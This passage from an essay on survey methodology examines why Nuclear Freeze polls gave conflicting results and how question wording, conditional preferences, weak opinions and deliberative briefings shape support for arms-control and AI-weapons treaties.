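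Much of the contradiction disappeared when Graham compared similar questions. People supported the plan when the question emphasised defence in general, and rejected it when the question emphasised cost or mentioned nuclear weapons. His explanation was that people answer the question in front of them, not the policy question that experts assume lies behind it.

The Freeze polls can be sorted in the same way.

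| Freeze described in the question | Support in each poll |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 74%, 72%, close to 70%, about 72% |
| Both stop and the Soviets have an advantage | 30%, at most 39% |
| Only the United States stops | 22% |

Support varies by only a few points among polls that described a freeze by both countries, but it differs by more than 30 points between those polls and the rest. The 70 percent and 30 percent figures that people quoted came from polls about different policies, so they don't conflict.

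This order shows that respondents noticed the terms, but not that they had opinions beforehand, because people who build their answers from the wording would produce the same pattern. Graham warned against reading consistent views into the public's inconsistent answers. Americans thought Star Wars would both encourage the Soviets to negotiate and intensify the arms race. He said that only further analysis and specially designed polls could explain why they held both views.

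No more than a quarter of respondents were following the debate closely. About three-quarters also believed that the United States already had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons, when it had none. Many people who were asked about building a missile defence therefore thought the country already had one.

An older survey in Graham's collection gives some idea of how people respond to a series of conditions. In June 1964, the National Opinion Research Center asked people to rate, from −3 to +3, how desirable it would be to put anti-missile missiles around American cities, then repeated the question with various drawbacks and assumptions. Sixty-one percent gave the plain proposal the highest score, but only 29 percent did so if there was some risk of firing the missiles by accident. Later in the series, 67 percent gave the highest score when asked to suppose that the missiles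 could shoot down about nine in ten attacking missiles. That share fell to 42 percent when they could stop only one in three.

People evidently considered the risk of an accident for one question, then set it aside when the interviewer offered a more attractive assumption. We would expect this if people accept a premise just to answer the question, and it suggests that the 30 percent in the Times/CBS poll need not mean that people had stopped supporting the plain freeze. But people with weak opinions could also have changed their answers with each new condition. The interviewers would have needed to repeat the plain question at the end to see whether the answers returned to 61 percent.

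### How many people might have expected a Soviet gain

If people have conditional preferences and answer the plain question according to their own expectations, a simple formula connects the two poll results. Let p be the share of the public who believe that the rival would gain. Then

baseline support = p × support if the rival gains + (1 − p) × support if it does not.

Baseline support was 72 percent, and support if the Soviets gained was 30 percent. The Times/CBS poll did not ask about a freeze that definitely gave the Soviets no advantage, so the last figure has to be an assumption. With 85 percent, the formula becomes

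72 = 30p + 85(1 − p),

which gives 55p = 13, so p is about 0.24. On these assumptions, roughly a quarter of Americans expected the Freeze to give the Soviets an advantage, and the rest expected it not to.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed figure.

| Assumed support if the Soviets do not gain | Implied share who expect a Soviet gain |
|---|---|
| 75% | 7% |
| 85% | 24% |
| 95% | 35% |
| 100% | 40% |

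The calculation also assumes that people either expect a Soviet gain or don't, that those who do picture an advantage of the size the question described, and that asking the plain question first did not affect the second answer. The most doubtful assumption is that people who really expected a Soviet gain would support a freeze at the same 30 percent rate as the whole sample did when told to imagine one. They may have been more hawkish than average. They may also have included people who had thought about the imbalance and decided that it didn't matter.

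The poll's own question on nuclear strength gives a reason for caution, because 47 percent thought the United States was already behind. The formula allows at most 40 percent, even if everyone else supported a freeze. If all 47 percent expected a freeze to preserve a Soviet advantage, more than 30 percent of them must have supported it anyway. Alternatively, some of them may not have expected a freeze to have that effect.

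Used carefully, the formula can still be used to estimate how much of the public the Freeze's opponents had to persuade. Under the 85 percent assumption, support would have fallen to 50 percent only if about 64 percent of the public had come to expect a Soviet gain. If opponents had convinced half the public, support would have been 57 or 58 percent. A 42-point drop when a poll question asks people to imagine a Soviet advantage is therefore consistent with a much smaller drop when politicians argue that the advantage is real.

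The formula treats 30 and 85 percent as fixed features of the public. If opinions are so weak that those figures change with the order of the questions or the last argument people heard, p has no meaning.

### Letting people say they have no opinion

A pollster can look for weak opinions by making them easy to admit. In a split-sample experiment, half the respondents could hear the usual question and the other half could hear it with "or haven't you thought much about this?" added. If many of the 42 percent who changed their answers said they hadn't thought much about it, the swing would shrink. If their support instead depended on firm conditions, the swing would stay about the same size among the people who still gave an opinion.

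Gallup's 1983 survey suggests that some people were undecided. In it, 33 percent of evangelicals and 23 percent of the public had no opinion on Reagan's handling of nuclear arms. Jim Bell, the Gallup consultant, thought many evangelicals were poorly informed rather than torn between two positions. But only 9 percent of other Americans had no opinion on the Freeze. Perhaps they had made up their minds about it, or perhaps "an immediate, verifiable freeze" was easier to approve of than a president's whole nuclear policy.

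In the 2023 survey by Smetana and colleagues, by contrast, nearly everyone took a side. Fourteen percent opposed negotiating a replacement for New START with Russia, and between 84 and 88 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported it. Half the sample had never heard of the treaty, so some supporters would probably have answered "no opinion" if the researchers had encouraged that answer.

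The test is imperfect because a cautious person with a real preference may decline to answer if she doesn't feel like an expert, and a confident person may answer without having thought about the question.

### Measuring the strength of feeling

A yes-or-no poll question counts strong and weak supporters of a freeze the same, but asking how strongly people feel separates them. If weak opinions cause the swing, the people who withdraw their support should mostly be lukewarm supporters. If conditional preferences cause it, enthusiastic supporters should withdraw theirs too, because someone can strongly want a fair freeze and just as strongly oppose an unfair one.

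In the 2023 survey, 88 percent of Americans favoured arms-control talks with China, but only 38 percent did so strongly, a difference that the total alone doesn't show.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent of adults favoured an international treaty to ban autonomous weapons. The survey also had people rate the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Sixty-six percent rated it above 5, 18 percent gave it exactly 5 and 16 percent rated it lower. So at least 8 percent of the sample favoured the treaty but considered it no better than tolerable. Among independents, 63 percent favoured the treaty but only 50 percent rated it above 5, so at least 13 percent were lukewarm supporters whom an argument about rivals might sway.

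### Interviewing the same people again

The most direct test for weak opinions is to ask the same people the same question a few weeks later. When survey researchers did this on other issues, so many answers changed that they concluded, in the most extreme case, that up to 80 percent of people had no real position and had answered at random.

In the coin-tossing example, both polls would show 70 percent support. But half of the coin-tossers would give a different answer the second time, so 25 percent of the whole sample would change sides, with equal numbers moving in each direction.

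To explain the effect of a rival clause, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions more than once. Someone with a conditional preference should say yes to a plain freeze and no to a freeze that gives the Soviets an advantage, and should answer the same way in June as in May. But so should someone who accepts the premise only for the sake of answering. Re-interviews can therefore expose weak opinions, but they can't show whether people believe the premise. To find that out, the pollster would need a separate question, such as "Do you think a freeze would give the Soviets an advantage?"

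If someone's answer changed between May and June, news may have changed their mind. Or they may have held the same view throughout but pictured a small Soviet advantage in May and a large one in June.

### Hearing both sides before answering

Pollsters can use briefings to test whether people still support restraint after hearing both an argument about the rival and the reply to it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a short factual briefing, has them judge the strongest arguments on each side, and then asks for their recommendation. Experts with opposing views check the material beforehand.

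*Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) used this method in a January 2019 survey of 2,264 registered voters, with some questions asked of only half the sample. One question was whether to extend New START. Respondents learned that the treaty held the United States and Russia to equal numbers of long-range warheads and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The argument against extension was that Russia had violated a different agreement, the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles (INF), and that the United States should keep its options open. Forty-four percent found this argument convincing, 84 percent found the argument for extension convincing, and 82 percent favoured extending the treaty.

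The INF treaty was a harder test because Russia was accused of violating the treaty itself. Sixty-five percent of respondents were convinced by an argument for withdrawal that cited Russian violations and China's production of missiles the treaty denied to the United States. Yet 66 percent chose to stay in the treaty and keep working with Russia on both sides' complaints, while 30 percent chose to start withdrawing. So at least 31 percent found the argument for withdrawal convincing but still chose to stay.

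The last argument respondents read about the INF treaty was for staying in it, so the result could still be explained by people siding with whichever argument they read last. A more general question in the same survey fits that explanation less well. Respondents read an argument for having arms-control treaties with Russia, then a counterargument that treaties tie America's hands and prevent it from building a superior arsenal. Forty-five percent found the counterargument convincing, but 83 percent wanted to continue having treaties.

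The survey also contains evidence that a conditional preference persisted after voters heard arguments on both sides. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*, which brings together the Maryland results, reports voters' final choices on whether to phase out America's ageing land-based nuclear missiles. Sixty-one percent wanted to phase them out, but that included 28 percent who wanted to put more warheads on submarines and bombers to make up the difference and match the Russians. Only 33 percent were willing to leave the United States with fewer warheads in total. Another 32 percent wanted new land-based missiles. So 60 percent preferred an option that kept the American total from falling below Russia's.

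People were less consistent about smaller weapons. Two-thirds supported putting low-yield warheads on submarine missiles when they read that this would match a Russian capability. But when asked about the general principle, more people thought a basic ability to retaliate was enough than thought the United States had to match whatever type of weapon an enemy used. Evidently, the wording of a question can still affect people's answers after they have been briefed.

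The Maryland team used the same method for AI in the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 3,610 registered voters. Seventy-seven percent, including 71 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats, favoured working towards a treaty that would create an international agency to inspect large-scale AI projects. Member countries would have to accept inspections and would press other countries to do the same, but the proposal didn't say whether China would be a member.

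The objection about rivals was plainer in the 2025 question on autonomous weapons. One argument against the treaty was that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign it, or signed and cheated, would have an advantage over those that complied. Sixty percent found the argument convincing and 74 percent favoured the treaty, so at least 34 percent did both. Respondents also read in the same passage that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, which may be what convinced some of the 60 percent. They then read another argument against the treaty and, finally, one in favour.

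Support for this treaty was 81 percent in 2024. The Program for Public Consultation calls the 7-point drop since then a slight decline, but part of it may be due to a change in who was surveyed, from registered voters to all adults.

These surveys show that most people can still support restraint after hearing a serious argument about rivals, but not how much the argument reduced support. All the voters in the nuclear survey received the introductory briefing, so no group answered without it. Voters also learned from the briefing on New START that the limits were equal and that inspectors checked them, which reassured them on the two points that had worried the public in 1982.

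A modified version could distinguish all three explanations. The researchers would randomize which side's argument came last, ask respondents whether they believed the rival would gain, and interview them again a month later. If the order made a large difference and many answers changed within the month, weak opinions would be the best explanation. If the answers stayed stable, the researchers could use the question about belief to measure p directly, instead of inferring it from the formula, and to see how many supporters thought their condition was already met.
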